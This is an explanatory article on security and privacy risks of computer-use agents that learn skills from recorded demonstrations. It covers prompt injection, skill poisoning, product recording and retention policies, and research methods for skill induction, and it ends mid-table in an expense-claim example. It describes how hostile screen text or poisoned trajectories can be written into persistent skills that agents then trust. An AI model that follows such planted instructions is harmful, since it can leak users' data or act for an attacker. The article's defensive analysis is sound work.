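# Security risks of computer-use agents that learn procedures from observed user actions

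## What are agents that learn by watching, and where can they be attacked?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading the screen, choosing a next step, and clicking, typing or calling other tools. These agents can already do fairly complex work in desktop and web software, but they struggle with procedures that nobody has written down. *Work2Skill* (2026), a research project on turning recordings of people at work into instructions for agents, gives the example of a user who types "submit my reimbursement". The request doesn't specify which internal portal the company uses, which receipts to attach or what to check before sending. A new colleague would learn this by watching someone do the job.

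Some agents can now learn in a similar way. A person performs the task once while software records it, and this recorded performance is called a demonstration. The recording yields a trajectory, the ordered record of what appeared on the screen and what the person did. (Researchers also use "trajectory" for the record of an agent's own attempt.) In a step called skill induction, a model reads the trajectory and writes a skill, a saved procedure that an agent loads when a later task needs it. Most skills are text files, some with scripts or images attached. Replay means carrying out the procedure again with new inputs and whatever is on the screen at that time.

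Demonstrations can also teach a model through behaviour cloning, in which developers train it on many trajectories until it predicts the action the demonstrator took in each situation. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), which describes a desktop agent that learns from human recordings, says that training on human trajectories has substantially improved how such models plan. What the model learns is stored in its numerical weights, where a user cannot read or remove it. Skill induction leaves the weights unchanged and produces a file that the owner, or anyone else who gains access to it, can open, edit, copy and share.

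### From macros to skills

The idea of programming a computer by showing it what to do is about fifty years old. David Canfield Smith completed the first such system, Pygmalion, in 1975. Its users manipulated icons on the screen with sample data while the computer recorded the steps. *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) describes several related systems, including factory robots whose operators led the arm through a movement, a drawing robot that children as young as four could program, and the keyboard macros of the text editor EMACS. Progress was slow, and in his 1993 retrospective, *Pygmalion*, Smith wrote that programming by demonstration was "still waiting for a practical system to show its validity".

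The simplest agent that learns by watching is a macro recorder. The user presses record, performs some steps, and presses stop, and the computer can later repeat the same clicks and keystrokes. Allen Cypher wrote in the introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993) that the main failing of macro recorders is that they are "too literal". In his example, a user backs up the document "May Advertisement" by recording a drag from one screen position to another. After the windows move, the same drag puts the document "Phone Numbers" into a folder called "Price List". The failure is harder to notice when a macro selects spreadsheet cells A1 to A15. If a new employee joins the department and the month's sales figures run to A16, the selection leaves out the last figure.

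To do better, a system has to work out what the user meant, and one example is seldom enough to tell. Suppose a user selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in an email. Cypher lists several things this could mean, all of which produce the same recording: the subject of this message, the first four words of the subject, any subject that begins with "Re:", or every subject about next week's meeting. Halbert had encountered the same problem earlier, because an item in a demonstration may be a constant, a placeholder for something that changes each time, or something the user chose for a property it has, such as being first in a list. Decisions are even harder to infer, because a single recording shows only the branch the user took, and usually not the reasons for taking it.

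Researchers tried various ways around this. Halbert's own system, SmallStar, let the user correct the description of each item after recording. Cypher's *Eager* relied on repetition instead. When it detected a pattern, it highlighted in green what it predicted the user would select next, and it finished the task only after the user clicked its icon. Neither approach became common. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) called usability the critical barrier and also described a problem of too little data, since users rarely give more than a handful of examples and the system has to find the right program among infinitely many.

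Access to ordinary software was another obstacle. Paynter and Witten, in *Your Wish is My Command*, pointed out that nearly all the research systems ran only in special environments, often ones their developers had tailor-made. In the *Introduction* to the same collection, Lieberman mentioned a possible solution that "at first might seem like a crazy approach", in which the computer would interpret the picture on the screen, as a person does, and ignore the data underneath.

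Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have made that approach common. Anthropic added workflow recording to its browser extension in December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), and Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) dates the desktop version to July 2026. OpenAI offers a similar feature. These models also draw on a lot of background knowledge when they guess what the user intends. In the foreword to *Watch What I Do*, Alan Kay expected that someone would eventually connect "large complex models of human common sense" to user interfaces, and wondered whether users would still have to state their goals. Stating them seems to help. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* advises users to describe the goal, and any inputs that might vary, before they start. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking through the task aloud, since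 the screen alone doesn't show why someone skipped a step.

The resulting skill differs considerably from a macro. OpenAI's version covers when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. Screen positions matter much less than they do in a macro. A coordinate records where a click landed but not what the control there was for, so the *Work2Skill* recorder also saves, where it can, the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's or browser's structured list of the controls on screen, with their names and roles. *UI-Mate* (2026), an agent that works from demonstrations, leaves pixel coordinates out of the guidance altogether. The agent must find each control on the live screenshot, so it can look for a button that has moved.

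This flexibility creates a security risk. An agent that replays a skill has to read the page in order to act, so whoever writes the page can influence what the agent does. A macro doesn't respond to the text on the screen. The misplaced drag was an accident of layout, and nothing written on a web page could have changed the macro's next keystroke.

### Injection and poisoning

The underlying weakness is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from everything else in its input, which can include the user's request, the skill and the contents of an open web page.

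In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats them as instructions. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attacker is a third party with no direct contact with the application, and the person harmed is often the user. The agent may stop working properly, leak private data, or carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's or alongside it.

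Poisoning means corrupting the material an agent learns from so that the harm appears in later tasks. One established form targets the document collections that some AI systems search before they answer, where a planted document can change the response to particular questions. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how poisoning skills is different. A planted document goes straight into the model's input for one answer, but a planted trajectory has an effect only if a model takes it for a useful, recurring practice and writes that practice into a skill, and a later task then matches the skill. The attacker has more to get right, but a successful attack produces an instruction rather than just a piece of evidence.

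The two attacks can overlap. If hostile text appears on screen during a recording and the model copies its instructions into the skill, the attacker has used an injection to poison the skill. Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, but they don't all define success the same way. Chen and colleagues, for instance, count a trial as a success once the planted behaviour appears in the skill file, whether or not any agent acts on it.

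### Who can write to what the agent reads

*From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) treats every interface through which an agent receives or emits information as a trust boundary that an attacker may exploit. A procedure learned from a recording, such as one of an employee filing an expense claim, has these boundaries at four stages: recording, skill induction, storage and sharing, and replay.

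During recording, the employee supplies the clicks, the typing and any spoken commentary, but much of the rest comes from other people. Anthropic warns users that its recorder captures everything on the screen for the length of the session. That could include a supplier's invoice, the email it came with, the expenses website and a chat message that pops up. The recorder captures what these people wrote whether or not they know about the recording. A supplier whose invoices always pass through the process would need less luck than a stranger to get hostile text onto the right screen in those few minutes.

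In skill induction, a model reads the recording and drafts the procedure. When the system works from one person's recording, no new outsider gets in here, although everything the screen contained is now in front of a model whose job is to turn observations into instructions. Other systems learn from many people at once. SkillClaw, which Chen and colleagues examine, groups sessions from many users and synchronises the resulting skills across them. They write one round of this kind of learning as

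Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ⊕ E(F(Tₜ), Sₜ)

Here T is the pool of trajectories, F a filter or router, E the model that writes skills, S the stored collection of skills, and ⊕ the merging of an update into that collection. An attacker needs access only to T, and can get it in SkillClaw with one ordinary account or several fake ones. If a system learns offline from stored traces, the attacker could instead contribute a task or compromise a source of logs. SkillClaw's optional filters rate a session's quality but don't check its provenance, the record of where learned material came from and who contributed it. An error can last because each round in the formula starts from the previous round's skills, and SkillClaw's policy is to treat the current skill as the source of truth.

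Storing and sharing skills exposes them to a different group of attackers. A finished skill is a folder of files, and any person or program with write access to the folder can change it. Once people exchange skills, a skill's author may be a colleague, a plugin publisher or a stranger who posted it for download. An attacker at this stage doesn't need a recording and can write the hostile file directly. The folder may also contain scripts, which run as ordinary code. Anthropic tells users to review any skill they download before enabling it, but they can only do this if the skill is readable. Lau designed for this in CoScripter, an earlier tool for automating web tasks that stored shared scripts as plain-text steps so that users could see what a script would do before they trusted it.

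Replay probably exposes the agent to the most people, because the agent reads the live screen again each time. Website owners can write to that screen, and so can anyone who posts a comment on a page or sends the user an email or a document. On its product page for the browser extension *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic warns that pages can hide instructions meant to redirect the agent. People also tend to supervise this stage loosely, since they automate a task so they can stop attending to it. With CoScripter, Lau found that one wrong step usually made the whole script go wrong while the system still reported success, and that few users monitored it closely enough to notice, even though no attacker was trying to conceal the errors.

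### Why persistence matters

Suppose a page on the expenses site contains a hidden instruction to send receipts to an outside address. If the agent reads and follows it during replay, it affects that one claim. Later claims are affected only if the agent reads and follows the instruction again, and the site's owner can end the attack by deleting the text. But if the instruction enters the skill during recording, it can affect every later claim, even after the text is deleted from the page, and a colleague who installs the skill also gets the instruction.

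Deng and colleagues make the same point about agent memory in general, arguing that a single successful write can turn a temporary attack into lasting control. The security project OWASP separates the two problems in its 2026 list of risks for AI agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces the list, which has one entry for hijacking an agent's goal and another for poisoning its memory and context.

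An instruction inside a skill also gains authority. Developers can train a model to distrust commands on a web page, but the agent is meant to follow a skill. In its experiments, *Work2Skill* appended each skill to the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. A stranger's words on a screen could in principle end up there. A defence that checks only for instructions on web pages would then miss them.

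Persistence also helps defenders, because a skill is a file that a person can read before saving, compare with an earlier version and delete, whereas hostile text on a page may vanish before anyone investigates. A skill also takes effect only when a task matches it, so a poisoned expenses procedure should not affect the user's calendar. And the planted instruction must first survive induction, when the model discards much of what it saw because it seems incidental. An instruction that survives will probably read like any other step, and a user who skims the draft could easily approve it.

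## What do current products record and keep?

Products differ in how much a user can check before approving a skill and how much of the recording remains afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer recorders for the Mac. Two smaller projects, Cua and ClawMobile, publish more detail about the files a recording produces.

### From the first click to the saved skill

OpenAI launched Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 as a feature of Codex, its coding agent. Three weeks later it turned the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. A Tom's Guide reviewer found that Record & Replay now also works in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks (*ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*).

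The user opens the Plugins page, clicks the plus sign and chooses "Record a skill". The app suggests a prompt, which the user can edit to add context. After the user submits the prompt, the agent asks for permission to record. Once the user approves, the app captures what OpenAI describes as "the actions and window content needed to learn the workflow". Recording continues until the user stops it from the menu bar or an on-screen overlay, or tells the agent that the task is done. The agent then inspects the recording and drafts a skill, which the user can read and ask the agent to revise. To run the skill, the user opens a new thread and supplies the details that change each time, such as the file to upload or the dates for a report.

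Anthropic's Record a skill feature followed about a month later, and Android Authority reported its release on 21 July. It is part of Cowork, the section of the Claude app for longer tasks. The first time someone records, they must grant the macOS Accessibility permission, which lets the app track the mouse and keyboard, and the Screen Recording permission. They click "Start recording", leave the microphone on or mute it, and do the task. A bar on the screen counts the steps captured. Clicking "Done" sends the recording to Claude, and clicking "Discard" throws it away.

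An Anthropic recording can last about ten minutes, and the app shows a countdown during roughly the last minute. When the countdown ends, the app stops recording and sends everything captured so far, as it does when the user clicks "Done". A user who opens the wrong email while recording therefore has to discard the session before the countdown ends to keep it from being sent.

Claude reviews the recording and proposes a new skill on a card, which the user can save or dismiss. According to Anthropic, if the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead, and the card names the skill and offers an "Update" button. Users have to expand the card to read the proposed text, so they can apparently approve a new skill or an update without reading it.

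An update to a skill probably deserves more attention than a new skill, because it changes something the user already trusts. If an employee who has used the same expenses skill for months records a travel claim, Claude might treat the recording as an improvement to that skill, and one click would change how every later expense claim works. Anthropic's instructions mention no line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions.

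| | Record & Replay (OpenAI) | Record a skill (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | macOS | macOS, on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Regions | Initial release excluded the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland | No regional limits listed |
| Permissions | Computer Use must be on, which needs Accessibility and Screen Recording; the user also approves the recording | Accessibility and Screen Recording |
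| What it captures | Actions and window content; no mention of voice | Video of the screen, clicks, typing and, unless muted, voice |
| Time limit | None stated; runs until the user stops it | About 10 minutes |
| What remains | The skill; no stated retention period for the recording | The skill and a set of screenshots, but no video or audio |
| Review of the draft | The user can read it and ask for changes | The user saves or dismisses a new skill, or applies or dismisses an update |
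| How an administrator turns it off | Set `computer_use = false`, which also disables Computer Use | Turn off Cowork |

The regional limits on Record & Replay still seem to be in place. OpenAI's enterprise release notes up to 26 October 2026 mention no wider release. But Computer Use, the feature that lets the agent operate desktop apps, did become available in the restricted regions, according to *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's community forum.

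Neither company documents a setting that turns off only recording. In OpenAI's product, an administrator who turns off recording also stops the agent from operating desktop apps. In September OpenAI added rules that let administrators allow or block particular websites and apps. OpenAI describes these rules as controls on what the agent uses, so they may not keep a blocked app out of a recording.

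Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes an even broader switch, which turns Cowork on or off for the whole organisation. Cowork is on by default, except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA, the US rules on health data. Enterprise customers can enable Cowork for specific teams, but Anthropic doesn't offer recording on Enterprise plans. The owner of a Team plan can therefore block recording only by turning Cowork off for everyone. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't tie recording to computer use. On Team plans, members can record their screens in tasks that start from the "Cowork" option, even though the agent can't operate the desktop in those tasks.

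### Recorders that document their files

Cua is a set of tools for developers who build computer-use agents. Its recorder differs from the other two because the user performs the task on a separate machine, an isolated computer called a sandbox. Cua's *Record a demonstration -> create a skill* describes the process step by step. The user starts the recorder from the command line and works in the sandbox through VNC, a protocol for viewing and controlling a remote screen. The recording times out after 30 minutes.

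When the user stops recording, Cua's tool extracts a video frame for each click or keystroke, and a vision-language model writes a caption for each step. The default captioning model comes from Anthropic, but users can choose an OpenAI model instead. The tool then saves the skill to a folder on the user's disk without asking for approval, though the user can print the text and delete the skill afterwards. The same folder holds the full video, a log of input events, the trajectory and a screenshot for each step. Cua mentions no expiry date for any of these files.

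Working in a sandbox should reduce accidental capture, since the user's own email and chat notifications normally appear on a different screen. But the raw recording is stored in the same folder as the skill, so a user who sends a colleague the whole folder also sends the video.

ClawMobile, which builds skills from demonstrations on phones, handles sharing more carefully. Its share links expire and give access only to the generalised skill, not the recording behind it. ClawMobile's *Privacy & data* is also unusually explicit about what a recording can include: a screenshot of every step, the position of each tap and swipe, the app in use, and typed text, "including passwords or codes entered during the demo".

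The hosted version of ClawMobile collects recordings only from users who opt in. It keeps them for a limited time, though the documentation gives no number of days. ClawMobile's server stores working files during a session and wipes them when the session ends. Skills last until the user deletes them, and the service stores them in versions, so a password that a user edits out of a skill may remain in an earlier version.

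### What a recording picks up by accident

Passwords are the most obvious problem. A password field usually shows dots, so a screenshot may not reveal the password, but a log of typed text can. Signing in before the recording starts avoids most of this risk, unless the website requires the password again during the recording.

OpenAI recommends realistic inputs but tells users to avoid secrets and sensitive data, and to stop when the task is complete rather than go on to unrelated tidying up. Anthropic tells users not to type passwords or secrets, and not to display sensitive information or private conversations. It also asks them to close any files, apps and conversations they don't want to capture.

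This is sensible advice, but the user has to do nearly all the work in advance. Its aims also conflict, because a realistic expense claim has a real supplier and amount, and quite possibly a bank account number. Tom's Guide suggests demonstrating the task with a sample that contains no account numbers, which is probably the best compromise. However, a sample claim replaces only the data that the user chooses. It doesn't protect other people's messages, such as those in the inbox where the user looks for the receipt.

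A microphone that is on for narration can also pick up a colleague at the next desk. Users can mute it, but then they lose the spoken commentary.

Some captured text may not be visible to the user. OpenAI's separate Appshots feature attaches a screenshot of the frontmost window to a chat, together with any text the app makes available. OpenAI notes that this text can extend beyond the visible area, but doesn't specify whether Record & Replay gathers "window content" in the same way. If it does, scrolling a confidential paragraph out of view wouldn't keep it out of the recording.

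### What leaves the computer and what stays

Anthropic's recorder sends the whole recording to Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't keep the video or audio afterwards. It does save a set of screenshots in the Cowork task, which the user can see by expanding a step called "Recorded demonstration". Deleting the task removes the screenshots. The skill is in a different part of the app, so a user who wants to remove every trace of a recording presumably has to delete the skill too.

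Where those screenshots are stored probably depends on where the task runs. When Cowork runs locally, Anthropic stores the conversation history on the user's computer, outside its standard retention rules, and administrators can't centrally manage or delete it. When Cowork runs in the cloud, the default on Team plans, Anthropic saves sessions and files to the member's account. If an employee accidentally records a customer's medical details in a local session, the employer may have to ask that employee to delete them.

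OpenAI publishes much less about Record & Replay. Its guide doesn't explain whether the recording leaves the Mac, which parts of it the company keeps, or for how long. This gap is significant because recordings have no time limit. A user who forgets to press stop may record an extra hour and can't tell from the guide what will happen to it.

Deleting the recording doesn't remove private information that a model has already copied into the skill. While drafting the steps, the model might include an account number, a customer's name or a web address that contains an access code. Anthropic advises against putting passwords or API keys, the codes that give software access to a service, directly into a skill. A customer's name is harder to spot than a password because it looks like an ordinary part of the instructions.

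Automatic redaction can miss sensitive content. When a user shares a snapshot of a Codex chat with colleagues, the software removes text that matches known patterns for secrets. OpenAI still asks users to review the snapshot, because sensitive file paths, images and other content may remain. If the user made the recording in that chat, there could be a lot to review.

Replaying a learned procedure can also create new copies of what is on screen. When Claude works in a browser, automated safety checks can process the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of it in its record of the check. Even if a user demonstrated the expenses task with invented figures and then deleted the recording, these screenshots could still show real claims each month. The copies serve a security purpose, but the retention rules for the original recording don't cover them.

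### Features that watch continuously

A demonstration has a beginning and an end, so the user can close private windows before it starts. OpenAI has also built features that collect information for as long as they are switched on and turn it into memories, which are notes the assistant can consult in later conversations.

The first was Chronicle, an optional research preview for the Mac that captured the screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that background agents summarised recent activity from selected screenshots, text extracted from them, timing information and the locations of local files. OpenAI processed the screenshots on its servers. It said it didn't use them for training, and didn't keep them there afterwards unless the law required it. On the user's computer, Chronicle deleted captures older than six hours while it was running, but OpenAI didn't promise that they would be deleted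 when it wasn't.

OpenAI warned that Chronicle increased the risk of prompt injection from on-screen content. It told users to pause Chronicle before meetings and not to record communications with other people without their consent. It also disclosed that the memories were unencrypted text files. When Codex drew on them in a later session, OpenAI could use their contents to improve its models if the user's settings allowed it.

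In August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which takes no screenshots. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Computer History logs clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It doesn't record sound or private browsing. The event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI processes the events on its servers to produce memories. The company says it doesn't keep the events after processing or train on them, according to 9to5Mac.

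The memories last until the user deletes them. They are still unencrypted, and Constantin points out that any program running under the same macOS account could read them. The temporary event files have more protection. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI isolates them within ChatGPT's own storage area.

Computer History is off by default. In business and enterprise workspaces, an administrator has to allow it before members can opt in. Users can choose which apps and websites to include, pause collection, and delete the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the entire history. The first release excluded the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, but OpenAI extended it to Enterprise users there a week later.

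Dropping screenshots removes a lot of incidental material, such as photographs and the rest of an open inbox, but other people can still appear in the record. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* includes an invented but plausible page of such a history, in which the user replies to a named person's email about delivery dates and then asks the logistics team the same question. Kaspersky sells security software and has an interest in alarming its readers, but OpenAI evidently recognises the problem too. Its *Using your computer and browser* advises users to pause collection during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed.

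OpenAI still warns that malicious content in apps or websites can increase the risk of prompt injection. This suggests that some on-screen text reaches the model, even though the feature takes no screenshots.

Ben (2026) reports in *ChatGPT kann sich künftig merken, was ihr am Mac macht* that Computer History can also recognise recurring workflows and suggest skills or automations based on them. A user could then receive a draft procedure for a task they never meant to demonstrate, so they wouldn't have closed private windows or replaced a real invoice with a sample. The draft could draw on days of ordinary work with emails and web pages written by strangers.

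## How does a recording become a skill?

A raw recording makes poor instructions. *ShowUI-Aloha* reproduces part of a log of someone searching for a program on a Windows PC. The excerpt contains a click at (886, 1068), followed by separate entries for pressing and releasing the keys G, I, T, H, U and B. An agent that repeated these events exactly would have the same problems as old macro recorders. To do better, it needs to know that the click landed on the search bar and that the person probably wanted to open GitHub Desktop.

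There are three main ways to turn such a log into something an agent can use. A model can use the recording to write a text skill, which the agent later reads instead of the recording. A developer can put the demonstration itself, usually after some tidying, into the agent's context, which is the text and images a model receives at each step. Or a developer can train a model's weights on thousands of trajectories. Strictly speaking, only the first method produces a skill, but all three require working out what the recorded user was doing.

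### Writing a text skill

*Work2Skill*, published in October 2026, describes skill induction in unusual detail. Its recorder collects a video of the screen, a log of mouse and keyboard events and, where the application supports it, information from the accessibility tree, all aligned to the video's timeline. For each click, the software finds the controls whose boundaries contain the pointer. A button usually sits inside a panel inside a window, so the software gives priority to small, interactive controls over large ones. One click in the published data is recorded as "Left Click push button - Calendar", 3.9 seconds into the video, with a link to an image of the screen at that moment.

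If the software can't identify a control at the moment of the click, it may guess, using the nearest suitable accessibility event within three seconds. The image of an action's result can also mislead, because the recorder waits only a limited time for the screen to settle before capturing it. For example, the image after a click on "Submit" might show the page before the confirmation appears.

Full keystroke logging is off by default, so the log shows that the person typed something but not what, and the model has to read the value off the screen. This is better for privacy but may reduce quality. With the input log removed, along with the captions and click marks drawn on the images, the agent fully completed 17 of 64 tasks instead of 31.

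Next, a separate agent examines the evidence. The average office recording in the dataset lasts two minutes and contains 32 actions and 24 images. Loading a long recording whole would take up too much of the model's context, and a fixed sample could miss an important frame. So the agent reads the written task first, then chooses what to open: the logs, up to 20 images at a time, a stretch of video, or single frames at particular moments. If it can't tell what a click did, it might open the image of the click to identify the control, then a slightly later frame to see what changed.

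The agent writes the skill in the same conversation, so it can go back to the recording if it finds a gap in a draft. One task was to book a restaurant table for ten, look up three alternatives and save two of them as favourites. The agent made 30 tool calls, looked at 22 images, sampled the video twice and revised its draft once. The finished skill includes an instruction to recheck the date and party size, because the site may reset them between searches. It still refers to restaurants in the Scranton area, the location in the original request. A user who wants a table in another city would have to rely on the agent to disregard that line.

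Under a long set of authoring rules, the agent should replace names, dates, file names and other details specific to the recording with descriptions of what belongs there. It should keep formulas, thresholds, quantities, the order of steps and the conditions for stopping. It should remove misclicks unless they show how to recover from an error. Where the evidence is incomplete, the skill should either include an on-screen check for the agent that later uses it or state the limitation.

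One of these rules has some security value, whether or not the researchers intended it. The written task sets the goal, and a change that appears in the recording "does not authorize an extra persistent mutation", meaning a lasting change beyond what the task calls for. If an employee updated her phone number while filing an expense claim, the skill shouldn't tell later agents to update phone numbers. By the same reasoning, it should leave out a step that comes from a stranger's text on the screen. The researchers instruct the model to follow this rule, but no code enforces it.

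Code enforces a narrower set of checks. Before the run can finish, a program confirms that the agent opened the task file, gave each skill a valid name, a description and some content, and reread each skill after its last edit. It also warns about fixed coordinates, local file paths and timestamps. It doesn't check whether the procedure is correct, and the system never runs the skill at this stage. The program saves a digital fingerprint of each skill and a list of the evidence files the agent opened, but it doesn't link individual sentences to evidence, so a reviewer who finds a strange step can't tell from these records which file it came from.

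### A fixed sequence of stages

The parser in *ShowUI-Aloha* first cleans the recorded log by merging keystrokes into typed text, joining a press, a movement and a release into one drag, and removing the stray single click that precedes a double click. For each remaining action, the software extracts a full screenshot and a close-up, and marks where the action occurred with a semi-transparent red X or, for a drag, a red line. A vision-language model then receives both images and a short summary of up to three earlier steps, and describes what is on the screen, what the user seems to want, what the user did, and what should happen next.

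In the GitHub example, the model writes that the user is typing the name to find, and possibly open, GitHub Desktop. This is a sensible guess based on the search suggestions in the screenshot, but the user never stated that goal. The trace mixes such guesses with recorded facts. An agent that uses the trace treats it as a loose reference and plans each step from the current screen.

Without the accessibility tree, the model has to identify every control from the images. It also processes the actions once, in order, so it can't easily use information from step 30 to correct the description of step 5.

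*Work2Skill* tested whether it helps to let the agent choose its own order of work. It compared its agent with a version whose prompt prescribed a sequence of stages, keeping the model, tools and evidence the same. The freer version scored about four points higher out of 100 on the later tasks, but used about 13% more tokens to write each skill. The gain is modest, and the team compared its own method with an alternative it wrote itself. The prescribed version could also still look again at unclear steps, so this wasn't a direct test of a rigid pipeline.

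### Flat lists and grouped steps

Whichever process a developer chooses, the recorded steps need a format, and the simplest is a numbered list. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) compares such a list with a version that groups the same actions under named subgoals. In one example, the task is to make a slide's title bold and change its size to 36 points. The flat list has seven steps, including two identical presses of Ctrl+A that select different things. The grouped version puts one press under "Select title element" and the other under "Set font size", which makes the purpose of each clear. The fullest version also marks 36 as a value that can change.

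The researchers tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 85 Google Slides tasks. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, it passed 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with a flat list and 90.7% with grouped steps. On 42 precisely worded tasks, no format made a significant difference, presumably because the requests already contained what the agent needed.

The grouped format beat the flat one by only two tasks. In the detailed results, six tasks that failed without a demonstration passed with either format. The two tasks that separated the formats were making a title and subtitle consistent and making a slide look more professional. The agent completed both without a demonstration and with grouped steps, but failed them with the flat list, which seems to have confused it. This is thin evidence that grouping is better in general, although grouping takes little effort and the agent still completed every vague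 task it could do without a demonstration.

Marking the values that can change made no measurable difference, nor did adding notes on the state of the screen before and after each subgoal. The test may have given the markings little chance to help, because each demonstration belonged to the task it accompanied and the agent would seldom have needed to swap one value for another. On two of the precise tasks, however, the demonstration contained colours or coordinates that didn't fit. The agent failed those tasks with every format, although it had passed them with no demonstration. It had apparently copied a detail that it should have treated as an input, the fault Cypher found in macro recorders.

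### Keeping the demonstration in view

*UI-Mate*, which a Tencent team published in August 2026, has a component called DemoCUA that gives the agent a tidied demonstration while it works. Beforehand, a vision-language model describes each recorded step, and the software divides the demonstration into subtasks. Each subtask has three parts:

sₙ = (ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ)

Here n is the subtask's number, ℓ is its goal, v is a test for whether the goal has been met, and u is a list of the demonstrator's actions, described in words. For an expense claim, ℓ might be "attach the receipt", v would be whether the file's name appears under the form, and u would list opening the file picker and choosing the file.

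The agent sees the goals of all the subtasks as a checklist, but the detailed steps of only the current one. When the screen passes the test, the agent reports that the subtask is complete and the software moves on to the next. The developers found that a model given the whole demonstration could lose track of its progress and follow steps from a later stage. One long demonstration, in which a person built part of a video game, contained 323 actions in seven subtasks.

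The text DemoCUA produces is much like a skill, since a model writes both from a recording. But it follows one person's path through one task, while a skill is meant to describe the general procedure. DemoCUA's user also chooses which demonstration to attach to a new task.

A model trained with demonstrations can learn to copy the listed steps and ignore the screenshot if the next step on the list is nearly always right. The developers therefore varied how closely the demonstration matched the screen in the training examples. In most examples the two match, and the model should follow the demonstration. In some they partly differ, for example because an expenses site has added a page that requires a project code, and the model should use the screenshot to correct the mismatched steps. In others the demonstration is unrelated to the current screen, and the model should ignore it.

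The developers also removed small steps, such as clicking on a field, scrolling and closing pop-ups, from the demonstrations used in training. The model still had to produce these steps, which it could work out only from the screenshot. The finished agent receives the full list of steps, because by then it should have learned to treat the list as advice. The training examples came from agents' attempts at altered versions of existing tasks. The team scored each attempt, kept those that met its quality thresholds and repaired some that fell short.

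If the demonstration and the screen conflict, the agent follows the screen. In the developers' words, "the observation retains veto power over the demonstration". This makes sense when a website changes its layout, but it also means that the agent has been trained to set aside a user's demonstrated steps because of what is on the page. None of these kinds of example covers a page written to mislead the agent.

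### Training on many trajectories

After behaviour cloning, an agent needs no demonstration to consult while it works. *UI-Mate* uses a typical objective in its general training, which can be written as

L(θ) = −E[ (1/m) Σₖ log π_θ(yₖ | c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and θ is the model's weights. Each training example is a pair (c, y) taken from one step of a trajectory. The context c contains the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screenshot. The response y is what the model should produce in that context. It contains an action, such as clicking "New claim", and sometimes written reasoning before the action.

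The response has m tokens, which are words or parts of words, and yₖ is token number k. The term π_θ(yₖ | c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to that token, given the context c and the tokens before it. Σₖ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, and 1/m turns the sum into an average, so that long responses don't count for more than short ones. E averages the result over all the training examples. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive.

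A recorded token contributes about 0.1 to the average if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts θ to lower the average, which makes the recorded response more likely in similar situations.

The formula does not account for whether the recorded action was correct or safe. To address correctness, the developers keep only trajectories in which a check confirms every required outcome. An action that completes the task but also causes harm could still pass this kind of check.

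Behaviour cloning also needs a lot of data, which is expensive to collect by hand. One dataset of 22,000 tasks took six months to annotate and cost more than $32,000. Tutorial videos are far more plentiful, but they don't record the user's clicks and keystrokes. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovers these missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two consecutive screenshots and predicts what the person did between them.

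The training data for this model came from an automated browser that visited web pages, performed random actions and saved a screenshot before and after each one. This produced about 600,000 examples in which the action was already known. The model learned to recognise six types of action: click, release, scroll, type, wait and move. A drag is a combination of a click, a move and a release. The model also predicts where a click landed and what text someone typed.

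The team then searched YouTube for tutorials covering 69 applications. They used another model to discard frames showing presenters talking to the camera, zoomed-in views or blurred transitions, and ran the inverse dynamics model on the remaining frames. This produced 53,125 trajectories without manual labelling. Anyone can upload a tutorial, and the filter checks only whether a frame is a clean screen recording, not who made the video or whether the procedure is sound.

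On web examples held back from training, the model identified the whole action correctly, including any position or text, 91.7% of the time. That is a good result for one step, but if errors were independent, a ten-step trajectory would be entirely correct only about 42% of the time. Accuracy on the videos could also be lower, since many of them show desktop programs such as Photoshop rather than web pages. The model can't label keyboard shortcuts at all, because the web data rarely contained them.

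Mistakes in the labels can harm an agent's performance. When Song and colleagues trained one agent on labels that a less accurate method had produced for the same videos, it performed worse than it had with no extra training. The loss rewards a model equally for reproducing right and wrong labels.

The same trajectories can also serve as demonstrations in an agent's context. For each new task, the system retrieves three relevant examples and places them before the agent's usual instructions. The labels contain only actions, so another model writes a reason for each one. As with the GitHub search, these reasons are guesses about what a person was thinking.

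### An expense claim from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an agent to learn how to file an expense claim and records herself claiming for a train ticket. She opens an email, saves the PDF receipt, goes to the company's expenses site and clicks "New claim". She selects the category "Travel", enters 12 November and £86.40, chooses cost centre 4410, attaches the receipt and clicks "Submit". The page then shows "Awaiting approval". Partway through, she dismisses a chat message from a colleague.

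A model that followed the *Work2Skill* authoring rules might sort these details as follows.

| Detail in the recording | Place in the skill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date, amount and receipt file | Inputs | The next purchase will have its own |
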